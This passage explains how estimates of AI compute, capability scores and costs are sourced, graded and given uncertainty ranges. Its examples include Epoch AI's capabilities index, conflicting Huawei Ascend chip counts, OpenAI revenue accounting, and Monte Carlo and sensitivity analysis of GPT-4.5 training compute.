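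Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That score puts Fable 5.2 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the distance between the two anchors. The number itself depends on the values Epoch AI chose for the anchors. If they had been 0 and 1, the same result would be 2.2. So although 174 is 16% more than GPT-5's 150, that doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable.

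Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. In the formula, a 10-point gain always multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Practical usefulness need not rise in equal steps, though. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

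A model's score can change without a retest, because new results for other models can alter a benchmark's estimated difficulty. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166, three points below the later figure. This difference is more than half of Fable 5.2's five-point lead, so anyone comparing two models should take both scores from the same version of the index.

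Epoch AI recently changed how it calculates uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model, and the published score is their average. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The method also allows direct comparisons between models, and Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

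"More capable" in these comparisons means better across the benchmarks in the index. Developers may publish only their best results, a problem Epoch AI reduces by running its own tests and using independent ones. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this can still make a model's score too high. To receive a score, a model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, after adjustments that put the benchmarks on a common scale.

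A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee found that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index but trailed it by three on a version of the index for software engineering.

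## Ranking the sources behind each input

The estimates described so far rely on numbers that somebody else supplied, such as Meta's chip-hours, an analyst's price for a rack of Blackwell chips or an expert's guess at how long a METR task takes. These sources deserve different amounts of trust, but AI researchers don't seem to share a scheme for ranking them, so each project makes its own.

*Input Provenance*, the documentation of a model that forecasts the supply of AI compute, rates an input "high" if the number comes directly from a named public source, "medium" if the modeller derived it from such sources, and "low" if it is a placeholder or a distant extrapolation. These ratings describe where a number came from, not how accurate it is. The model's H100 price of $30,000 has a "high" rating, although the same table gives list prices of about $25,000 to $40,000. Chip shipments for 2030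 have a "medium" rating, although the published range for the resulting stock runs from 20 million to 400 million H100e.

A single rating can't show at once how trustworthy the source is, how far the value may be from the truth, and how good the method is. There are established schemes for rating each of these, though most come from outside AI.

### Grading the source, the value and the method

Intelligence officers grade a source separately from what it reports. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard, a version of the system often called the Admiralty code. A letter from A to E grades the source's past reliability, and F is for a source that nobody has used before. A number from 1 to 5 grades the claim itself, from "confirmed by other sources" to "improbable", and 6 means there is nothing to compare it with. If a usually reliable source makes a claim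 that nobody can judge, the grade is B6.

The letter is most useful for analysts and journalists, because people can check their past estimates against later disclosures. But the definitions are vague. The standard doesn't specify how often a "usually reliable" source has to be right, and officers reportedly give most sources a B2, which sounds positive but commits them to little. The British system in HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)* also separates what a source knows personally from what it doesn't. This matters for AI figures because a journalist may get the same number from an engineer who ran a training job and from a former colleague who heard about it.

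Epoch AI's confidence labels indicate how precise an estimated value is. Each label corresponds to a 90% interval around the estimate, extending a factor of 3 in either direction for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers a range from 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is too wide to show whether the model exceeds the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or California's threshold of 10²⁶.

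Epoch AI labels each estimate according to which inputs are missing and how much each could change the result. An estimate is "Confident" if it needs no assumptions. It can also be "Confident" if only the utilization is missing, because utilization usually varies by much less than a factor of 3. Further ambiguity can move the estimate to "Likely", and one built almost entirely from plausible ranges is usually "Speculative".

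Each model has one label for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and the label describes the least certain of the three. A researcher who discards every entry labelled speculative may therefore lose parameter counts that the developers published exactly. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the labels were only later defined in terms of 90% intervals, so labels in old copies of the database may not follow that definition.

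The IPCC (2008), the United Nations' panel on climate science, uses tiers to grade methods. Governments usually estimate emissions by multiplying an activity, such as burning fuel, by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit of fuel. A Tier 1 method uses a default factor, Tier 2 uses information specific to the country, and Tier 3 usually involves detailed modelling. The equivalent for training compute might be:

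| Tier | Method for estimating training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chip time with a standard utilization of 40% |
| 2 | Chip time with the utilization that the same developer reported for a similar run |
| 3 | A count of the operations in every layer, including attention |

The IPCC recommends the higher tiers for the categories that matter most to a country's total, unless they cost too much. But a better method doesn't make up for bad inputs, so a layer-by-layer count is still a guess if the model's size comes from a rumour. The numbering can be confusing because the IPCC's Tier 1 is the simplest method, while people who rank sources usually put the best ones in tier 1.

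IFRS 13, the IFRS Foundation's accounting standard for valuing assets, ranks inputs by how observable they are. A Level 1 input is a quoted market price for an identical asset. Level 2 covers other observable information, such as the price of a similar asset, and Level 3 covers inputs the company can't observe and has to estimate. The whole valuation takes the level of its lowest-ranked significant input. By this rule, the ImageGPT estimate would be Level 3 because Epoch AI had to assume the utilization, even though the chip time came from OpenAI and the peak speed from a datasheet.

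Under the same standard, the level assigned to an outside firm's price depends on the inputs the firm used, regardless of its reputation or technique. Likewise, a respected analyst's chip count is only as observable as the prices and production figures behind it.

### A working list of source tiers

The following order suits most figures about AI compute and cost. It ranks sources by how directly the person or organization behind each one usually knows the fact, and how accountable they are for stating it.

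| Tier | Source | Good evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audited filings | Revenue, spending and sometimes units sold | Individual products and future plans |
| 2 | Developers' technical reports and official statements | Chip-hours, model size and other facts that only the company knows | Undefined totals and claims that help to sell the product |
| 3 | Permits and satellite images | Construction dates, building size and power equipment | The type and number of chips inside |
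| 4 | Court documents and investigative reporting | Internal figures that the company would not volunteer | Definitions and missing context |
| 5 | Named analysts | Prices, product mix and supply chains | Exact quantities |
| 6 | Inference by analogy | Filling a gap that no source covers | Anything unusual about the case |

Each claim is ranked separately, so the same organisation can be in different tiers. OpenAI is a tier 2 source for its own power capacity. But its estimate of Anthropic's capacity, in a memo for investors, belongs no higher than tier 5, because OpenAI was an outsider with a commercial interest in the answer.

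Even an audited number can be wrong for the estimator's purpose. Cambricon's 2025 annual report implies that the company sold about 38,900 chips in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that only about 25,000 of them were AI chips, so using the total would overstate the number of AI chips by more than half. Filings are also better evidence for the present than for the future. According to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, the owner of the Indian company Yotta stated in a US stock-market filing that all 8,192 of Yotta's H100s were operational. Yotta also had 10,240 newer chips on order, but the owner later withdrew the registration, and nobody has confirmed that those chips arrived.

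Companies prepare some official statements more carefully than others. The State of AI Report counts 550,000 chips at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre, based on a September 2026 post by Elon Musk. The company's June prospectus gives 220,000. Both numbers could be right, since the company had three months to install more chips, but the newer one hasn't been through the legal checks that a prospectus requires. The index therefore notes that its source is a post. It also labels chips as deployed, installing or announced, so that a purchase agreement doesn't count as a working cluster.

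Outsiders can test some official claims directly. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on leading models and compares the results with the scores that developers report. Nobody outside the company can repeat a training run to check its chip-hours.

A satellite image can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much cooling it has, but estimating the number of chips from this requires assumptions. Epoch AI generally gives such estimates an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

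Journalists can obtain figures that a company would rather keep private, but they may see only part of a plan. The Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani, a cloud company operating in Malaysia, planned a cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips. In September 2026 Aolani announced that 22,000 new chips would bring its total to over 48,000, which implies that it had only about 26,000 at the time. The State of AI Report then removed the 36,000 figure from its chart. Court documents may also be incomplete, because each side submits the evidence that helps its case.

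Analysts rarely publish the models behind their numbers. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, but did not publish a breakdown between Trainium2 and older chips. Epoch AI calculated that this would mean roughly 1 million older chips, whereas SemiAnalysis' production chart suggested about 200,000. The disagreement matters less for estimates of total computing power than for chip counts, because each older chip has only about 30% of Trainium2's computing power.

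Analogy comes last because it assumes that the unknown case resembles a known one. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, so it assumed that the chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, like Huawei's previous model. This is a sensible guess, but it does not account for any change in the design.

### Huawei's output in 2025

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei would make in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and the lowest comes from the US government. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for the year "will be at or below 200,000" (TahawulTech). Three months later, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gave an estimate of 805,000. The bank Mizuho, the research firm Bernstein and Bloomberg also gave figures.

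| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 or fewer |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| Mizuho | not given | not given | about 700,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

Part of the difference may come from what the department counted. In August 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that the department expected Huawei to "indigenously manufacture" up to 200,000 chips. SemiAnalysis also counts chips with foreign parts. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got around export controls to obtain from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies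 and South Korean memory.

A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so SemiAnalysis' totals for 2024 and 2025 require about 2 million dies. The stock from TSMC could have supplied all of them. If the department excluded chips with TSMC dies, its total could be far below 805,000 even if it agreed with SemiAnalysis on how many chips Huawei shipped.

But this explanation is uncertain. The chairman was describing testimony by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Kessler, as reported, didn't limit the figure to Chinese-made chips. Patel and colleagues also expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for about 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. If they were right, 200,000 would be too low even if it counted only chips with Chinese-made dies. The definition can't also have excluded chips with foreign memory, unless the true figure was close to zero, because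 China's main memory maker had shipped little of the type these chips need.

Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis disagree by a factor of two about the 910C alone, so a difference in definition is even less likely to explain their gap. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 for 2025 can't be very precise, because it comes from halving a plan for 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays Bloomberg's report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs that year, "roughly double" the number for 2025.

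Epoch AI chose the SemiAnalysis figure because it came from semiconductor specialists who gave far more detail. Ranking an analyst above a government department is reasonable here, since neither had access to Huawei's records, although the department may have had secret intelligence that it couldn't publish.

The choice of source largely determines the result. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 chips were worth 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips, all of them 910Cs, the total would be about 150,000 H100e. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs, plus Epoch AI's own count of 910Bs, would give about 300,000 H100e. Both totals are far below the interval, so the interval evidently assigns little probability to Epoch AI having trusted the wrong source.

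### OpenAI's revenue in 2026

Even a company's revenue, which seems easier to establish than another country's chip production, depends on what is counted. In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue (its current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) of $70 billion. Axios then reported about $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Its sources said the higher number counted sales through partners in full.

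Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company passes $20 on to OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue from the sale is $100 if it counts the whole payment and $20 if it counts only its share. Someone who compared the September and October reports without knowing about these two ways of counting would conclude that OpenAI's revenue fell 29% in a month.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, so a comparison of the two companies should use $70 billion for OpenAI. An estimate of how much money OpenAI has for chips should start from $50 billion.

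Official figures for chips can hide similar problems, as when Nvidia's chief executive counted each Blackwell chip as two.

### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when several publications repeat one claim and readers mistake the repetition for confirmation. In May 2025, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) attributed its number to the technology site Wccftech. Saleem's article there, *Mizuho*, had taken the number from a note about Nvidia by Vijay Rakesh, a Mizuho analyst. A search would find at least two articles and a bank's forecast, but they all rest on one estimate.

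Under the NATO standard, a claim counts as "confirmed by other sources" only if it is certain that the new report has a different origin. If the officer can't guarantee that, the best grade is "probably true". TechNode's article therefore doesn't corroborate Mizuho's forecast. Bernstein's total of 700,000 might be independent support, but outsiders can't tell whether the two teams relied on the same contacts.

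The Commerce Department's figure spread the same way. TahawulTech, the House committee's letter and Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) all depend on statements by the department's officials. Bloomberg Law also reports that Huawei could make "just 200,000" chips, which turns Kessler's upper limit into an estimate.

Sometimes a retelling reverses the meaning of an estimate. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 chips after allowing for a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and thought Huawei could easily have made more with enough memory. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gave 805,000 as the number Huawei's suppliers could manufacture without the shortage. Wccftech made the same mistake and also described all 805,000 chips as 910Cs, although the original forecast included 152,000 of the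 weaker 910B. A reader who saw only these articles would think Huawei's output must be below 805,000.

To trace a figure, an estimator follows each attribution back to the person who counted or calculated it. An unusual number such as 805,000 is easier to search for than a round one, and the earliest publication date often points to the origin. The estimator then compares the original wording with later versions, checking the unit, the period and whether the number was a forecast, a capacity or a count. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* equates 2.9 million dies with 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, so reading "dies" as "chips" would overstate the number of chips by more than half.

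The original source may be a private document. An accurate citation then names both the source and the outlet that reported it, such as "Mizuho, as reported by Wccftech", because the journalist may have left out a qualification.

Even an original estimate may depend on someone else's. Epoch AI's total of about 800,000 Ascend chips relies mainly on SemiAnalysis' estimate of 805,000, so the close match between them is no reason to be more confident in either.

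### The input record

An estimator can prevent many of these mistakes by keeping a record for every input. This is what the record might look like for Epoch AI's count of 910Cs:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Ascend 910C chips that Huawei shipped in 2025, including those with foreign dies or memory |
| Value | 600,000 |
| Range | 300,000 to 653,000, the lowest and highest published figures for this chip |
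| Source | Patel and colleagues, for SemiAnalysis |
| Tier | 5 (named analysts) |
| Date | Published 8 September 2025, so partly a forecast |
| Adjustment and reason | Rounded down from 653,000 because the source is uncertain |

The reason in the last row is only an illustration, since Epoch AI just describes SemiAnalysis' figure as about 600,000. An estimator who writes down a reason has to have one, and a reader can then tell a correction for a known bias from a change that makes the answer look more plausible.

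The range also needs an explanation, because here it shows only how much the published figures differ, not a 90% interval. All the sources could be wrong in the same direction, or one could be too unreliable to justify widening the range.

The record should give both the date the source published the number and the period the number describes. Kessler, Mizuho and SemiAnalysis all made their estimates before the end of 2025, so none of them is a count of what Huawei produced that year.

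IFRS 13 requires companies to publish figures for their significant unobservable inputs and to describe how those inputs affect one another. An input record should do the same. In the ImageGPT estimate, for example, the peak speed depended on the assumed number format, so each entry should refer to the other. Otherwise someone might later correct the format and leave the peak speed unchanged.

When new evidence appears, the estimator should add the new value and keep the old one, with the date and the reason for the change. The State of AI Report, for example, removed the figure of 36,000 chips for Aolani from its chart but left a note giving the old figure, its source and the announcement that contradicted it.

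## Carrying uncertainty through the chain

Once every uncertain input has a range, the estimator has to work out the range of the final figure. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together usually gives too wide a range, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Laboratories face the same problem, and JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international standards bodies, set out the standard rules in its guide to measurement uncertainty, usually called the GUM.

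### Errors as factors

Most calculations in this field consist of multiplication and division. If the chip count is 20% too high, the compute estimate is 20% too high whatever the other inputs are, so it is convenient to describe errors as factors. A value known within a factor of 2 lies between half and double the estimate. "Plus or minus 100%" would put the low end at zero, which is impossible for a training run that took place.

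Estimators usually give such an input a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve and its value cannot be negative. The central estimate is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, and the value is as likely to be less than half that estimate as more than double it. Lognormal distributions also suit long chains, because the product of several independent lognormal inputs is lognormal.

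Lognormal distributions work less well for shares that can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China, gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the share of smuggling that has been detected. A lognormal distribution with that interval would exceed 100% in about 2% of draws, so an estimator needs a distribution that stops at 100%.

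*Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2008), the GUM's supplement on simulations, recommends a uniform distribution when only the lowest and highest possible values are known. This distribution treats every value between them as equally likely. Epoch AI uses uniform distributions for the prices of AMD's chips.

### Combining independent errors

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. For the chip-time formula, C = N × L × H × U, this gives:

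ln C = ln N + ln L + ln H + ln U

The error in ln C is therefore the sum of the errors in the other logarithms. Suppose two of those errors are a and b. The square of their sum is a² + b² + 2ab. If the errors are independent, a positive a is as likely to come with a negative b as with a positive one, so 2ab averages zero and only the squares remain. The same argument works for any number of inputs. If each input is known within a factor f, the factor F for the result is:

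(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + …

The rule also covers division, because dividing by an input only changes the sign of its logarithm, and squaring removes the sign.

Suppose an estimate multiplies three inputs, each known within a factor of 2, or one doubling. If their errors are independent, the squares of the errors add up to 3, so the product is known within √3, or about 1.73, doublings. That is a factor of 2^1.73, or about 3.3. If the errors always moved together, the product could be off by three doublings, a factor of 8.

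For small errors, JCGM gives a simpler version that adds the squares of the percentages and takes the square root, so errors of 10% and 20% combine to about 22%. The version with logarithms is exact for products of any size.

For example, Epoch AI estimated the price of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, at $33,000 to $42,000 and assumed that its successor, the GB300, costs 10% to 20% more. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives $36,300 to $50,400 for the GB300. Treating the two ranges as independent gives the narrower range that Epoch AI published, $38,000 to $49,000.

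An estimator must convert all the ranges to the same confidence level before combining them. Epoch AI's estimate of the Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Mississippi site had an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. On a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre and a 90% interval extends 1.645. The 90% factor is therefore 1.5 to the power of 1.645 ÷ 1.28, or about 1.68. Applied to the estimate of 320,000 chips, it gives a 90% range of 190,000 to 540,000.

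### Simulating the training compute of GPT-4.5

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. It works for distributions of any shape and for chains that mix multiplication with addition.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 using ranges for the number of H100s and the length of the training run. This example combines those ranges with Epoch AI's usual utilization range for large runs. It treats all three as 90% intervals of independent lognormal distributions and fixes the peak speed at 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the H100's 16-bit figure.

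| Input | Low end | High end | Median | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 | 1.58 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 | 1.35 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 38.7% | 1.29 |

The simulation follows the steps that OIML describes:

1. Choose the number of draws.
2. For each draw, pick a random value from every input's distribution.
3. Multiply the values to get a compute figure.
4. Sort the figures from lowest to highest.
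5. Take the middle figure as the median and the average as the mean. Cut off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% to get the 90% interval.

Three draws might look like this:

| Chips | Days | Utilization | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 130 | 36% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 81,000 | 118 | 43% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 95,000 | 150 | 38% | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With enough draws, the results settle at these values:

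| Result | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Median | 2.55 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Mean | 2.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90% interval | 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Because all three inputs are lognormal, the rule for independent errors gives the same interval without a simulation. The squared natural logarithms of 1.58, 1.35 and 1.29 add up to 0.367, and the square root of that sum corresponds to a factor of 1.83 in either direction.

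Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together would have given 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the same assumptions, that range has a more than 99% chance of containing the true value, so it is not a 90% interval. It also extends below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would leave it unclear whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the threshold, but fewer than 1% of the draws fall below it.

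OIML suggests running batches of at least 10,000 draws until the results stop changing in the digits that matter. More draws make the calculation more precise, but they add no information about OpenAI's chips, so they can't correct a wrong range for utilization.

There is more than one way to choose a 90% interval. The usual way is to cut 5% of the results from each end, but OIML also describes the shortest interval that contains 90% of them. For GPT-4.5, the shortest interval would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both are correct, so estimators should state which one they are reporting.

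### Why the mean is higher than the median

A draw at double the GPT-4.5 median is 2.55 × 10²⁶ FLOP above it, while a draw at half the median is only 1.28 × 10²⁶ below. The two are equally likely, so the high draws pull the average up. For a lognormal distribution:

mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, which equals the logarithm of the 90% factor divided by 1.645. The gap is only 7% for GPT-4.5, but it grows quickly with the uncertainty. If errors are lognormal, Epoch AI's confidence labels imply these ratios:

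| Label | 90% factor | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 1.25 |
| Likely | 10 | 2.7 |
| Speculative | 31 | about 9 |

The median is usually a better estimate of a single model's compute than the mean, since the true value is as likely to be above it as below. For totals, it is better to add means, because the sum of the means is the mean of the total, and medians don't generally have this property. Adding the medians of 100 speculative estimates with independent errors would probably give a total that is far too low, because a few of the models would have used much more compute than their median estimates.

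Dividing by an uncertain number can also make the mean differ from the median. Epoch AI puts the price of AMD's MI325X at $10,000 to $20,000, with every price in between equally likely. At the middle price of $15,000, $1 billion buys about 66,700 chips, which is also the median number of chips. The mean is about 69,300, because lowering the price by $5,000 adds more chips than raising it by $5,000 removes. Putting the average of each input into a formula therefore doesn't always give the average result.

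### Inputs that err together

The GPT-4.5 simulation treated the number of chips and the length of the run as unrelated. But a developer with a fixed amount of work would finish sooner on a larger cluster, so high chip counts should tend to come with shorter runs. The term 2ab then no longer averages zero. JCGM replaces it with 2 × r × s₁ × s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of the two logarithms and r is the correlation between them. The correlation runs from −1, when the errors in the two inputs always go in opposite directions, to +1, when they always go in the same direction.

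If the correlation r between chips and days is −0.5, the factor for GPT-4.5 falls from 1.83 to 1.61. If r is +0.5, it rises to 2.04. Ignoring a correlation can therefore make an interval too wide or too narrow.

Uncertainty ranges for sums are especially likely to be too narrow. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a laboratory calibrates against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. The total resistance of the ten in series is uncertain by 1 ohm, because an error in the standard affects all of them equally. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms. The same problem arises when an estimator adds up the chips Nvidia sold in ten quarters, after dividing each quarter's revenue by a price from the same analyst.

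Epoch AI had to deal with this in its smuggling estimate, one part of which multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It drew one value for all of 2024 but split 2025 into the periods before, during and after the months-long US ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, because some sellers seemed to handle far more chips during the ban.

Splitting the year into periods makes the total look too precise if the draws are independent. Suppose smugglers bring in about 100,000 chips in each of three periods, with a standard deviation of 60,000, or 60%. A high draw in one period will often offset a low draw in another, so the total of 300,000 has a standard deviation of only 104,000, or 35%. Splitting the year into 12 months, each with the same 60% uncertainty, would reduce the total's uncertainty to 17%, even though the estimator would know no more about smuggling.

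Epoch AI's solution was a shared shock for the year. Each run of the simulation draws one extra number and multiplies all three periods by it. The number comes from a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. If its median is 1, it falls between 0.44 and 2.28 in 90% of draws. A high draw raises all three periods together, so the errors it introduces can't cancel out across them. This follows JCGM's general advice to treat a common influence as a separate input.

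Epoch AI set the size of the shock to 0.5 because that made the spread for 2025 match the spread for 2024. This choice assumes that the two years are about equally uncertain, and the value is an adjustable input with no direct evidence behind it. But using independent draws would also have been an assumption, and a less plausible one, since the same gaps in reporting affect the whole year.

The uncertainty in the total also depends on whether sellers' volumes are assumed to vary together. For 2024, Epoch AI used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers and a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. If every seller in a run has the same randomly drawn volume, the total is known only within a factor of about 6. If each seller gets a separate draw, high and low draws mostly cancel out and the factor drops to about 2. Epoch AI considered the first range unrealistically wide and the second unrealistically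 narrow, so it combined a market-wide shock with separate variation for each seller.

### What the interval leaves out

A 90% interval is reliable only if the formula, the list of inputs and the definitions are right. The GPT-4.5 simulation assumed 16-bit training. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the peak speed doubles and the interval becomes 2.8 × 10²⁶ to 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which excludes the original median. An estimator who thought there was a 25% chance of this could use the 8-bit speed in a quarter of the draws.

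The same method works when sources conflict. If an estimator gave Bloomberg's lower count of Huawei's 2025 chips a 20% chance of being right, the low end of Epoch AI's interval would fall from 450,000 to about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

Sometimes an estimator knows that something affects the result but not by how much, or even in which direction. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020) recommends including such effects as extra uncertainty when there is no way to correct for them. When the estimate is a product, this means multiplying by another factor with a median of 1. If that factor's 90% interval ran from 0.8 to 1.25, the overall uncertainty factor for GPT-4.5 would rise only from 1.83 to 1.91. This approach can't account for effects nobody has thought of.

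Leaving out a category usually makes a total too low. Epoch AI leaves out Amazon's Trainium3, although the bank Morgan Stanley forecast in early 2025 that about 180,000 would be produced that year. Leaving out a category can also make another one too large. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sold no L40s, a less powerful chip, so its calculation treats any revenue from them as revenue from H100s. One analyst expected L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. At Epoch AI's average H100 price for that year, sales of that size would add 65,000 to 98,000 nonexistent H100s to the estimate.

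Even an accurate number can lead to errors if its definition is unclear or misunderstood. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed", which could mean delivered or already running, and it was unclear whether the figure was for the end of December or early February. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for these ambiguities. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate as a measure of all the foreign computing power available to Chinese companies would be a larger mistake. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered China, but Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal.

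The interval also does not cover simple mistakes. JCGM's measures of uncertainty exclude errors in recording or analysing data, which it expects people to find by reviewing the work. For example, Epoch AI accidentally counted Oracle chips twice, and no price range or utilization range would have accounted for that.

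## Finding which inputs decide the result

Sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain input contributes most to the width of an interval, such as the 90% interval for GPT-4.5's training compute. The interval alone doesn't show this. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, distinguish sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the result is. An estimator can use sensitivity analysis to decide which input to research further, and a reader can use it to see which assumptions are worth disputing.

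### Changing one input at a time

The method that needs the fewest calculations is to set each input in turn to the low end of its range and then to the high end, while keeping the others at their medians. For GPT-4.5 this takes seven calculations, including the one with every input at its median.

| Input | 90% range | Compute at the low end | Compute at the high end | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
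| Chips | 40,000 to 100,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 57% |
| Days | 90 to 165 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 25% |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 18% |

If the range for utilization were only a 50% interval, utilization would look less important than it is.

Some estimators instead change every input by the same percentage, such as 10%. This would not show which input matters most in the GPT-4.5 estimate, because the inputs are multiplied together, so raising any of them by 10% raises the result by 10%. The number of chips matters most only because it is the most uncertain input.

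### Shares of the variance

The last column of the table shows each input's share of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. For a product of independent inputs, the variance of the logarithm is easiest to use, because the squared logarithms of the inputs' uncertainty factors can be added. The factor for chips is 1.58, and its squared logarithm is 0.210. The total for all three inputs is 0.367, so chips account for 57% of the variance.

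These shares show how much an estimator could gain from better information. If OpenAI disclosed the exact number of chips, the uncertainty factor for GPT-4.5 would fall from 1.83 to 1.49, while disclosing the exact utilization would lower it only to 1.73.

When a calculation mixes multiplication with addition, an estimator can reuse the draws from a Monte Carlo simulation to find which inputs matter most. The squared correlation between an input and the result is approximately that input's share of the result's variance. This works only if the inputs are independent and the result changes roughly linearly with each one.

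### Inputs that act together

One-at-a-time tests can miss an input that matters only in combination with another. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone to arrive ten years late if the supply of chips stalls and algorithms also stop improving, but on time if only one of these happens. Starting from the case where neither happens, changing either input alone has no effect, so both inputs would appear irrelevant.

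Sobol indices measure such effects by varying all the inputs together. An input's first-order index is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the estimator learned the input's true value. Its total index also includes the variance the input causes in combination with other inputs.

If each problem in the example has an independent 50% chance of happening, the average delay is 2.5 years and the variance is 18.75. Learning that the chip supply will stall raises the expected delay to 5 years, and learning that it won't lowers it to zero. The variance of those two values is 6.25, a third of the total, so the first-order index for chip supply is one third. The index for algorithms is also one third, and the remaining third comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Each input's total index includes that interaction, so it is two thirds.

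A computer can estimate the total index of any input in a simulation:

1. Draw two independent sets of inputs, A and B, with perhaps 10,000 draws in each.
2. Copy set A, but replace the values of the chosen input with those from set B.
3. Run the model on set A and on the copy.
4. Average the squared differences between the paired results, halve that average, and divide it by the variance of the results.

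Repeating this for every input and running set B to get the first-order indices takes 350,000 runs for a model with 33 inputs. The method assumes the inputs are independent. If training runs on larger clusters tend to be shorter, there is no single correct way to divide the variance between chips and days.

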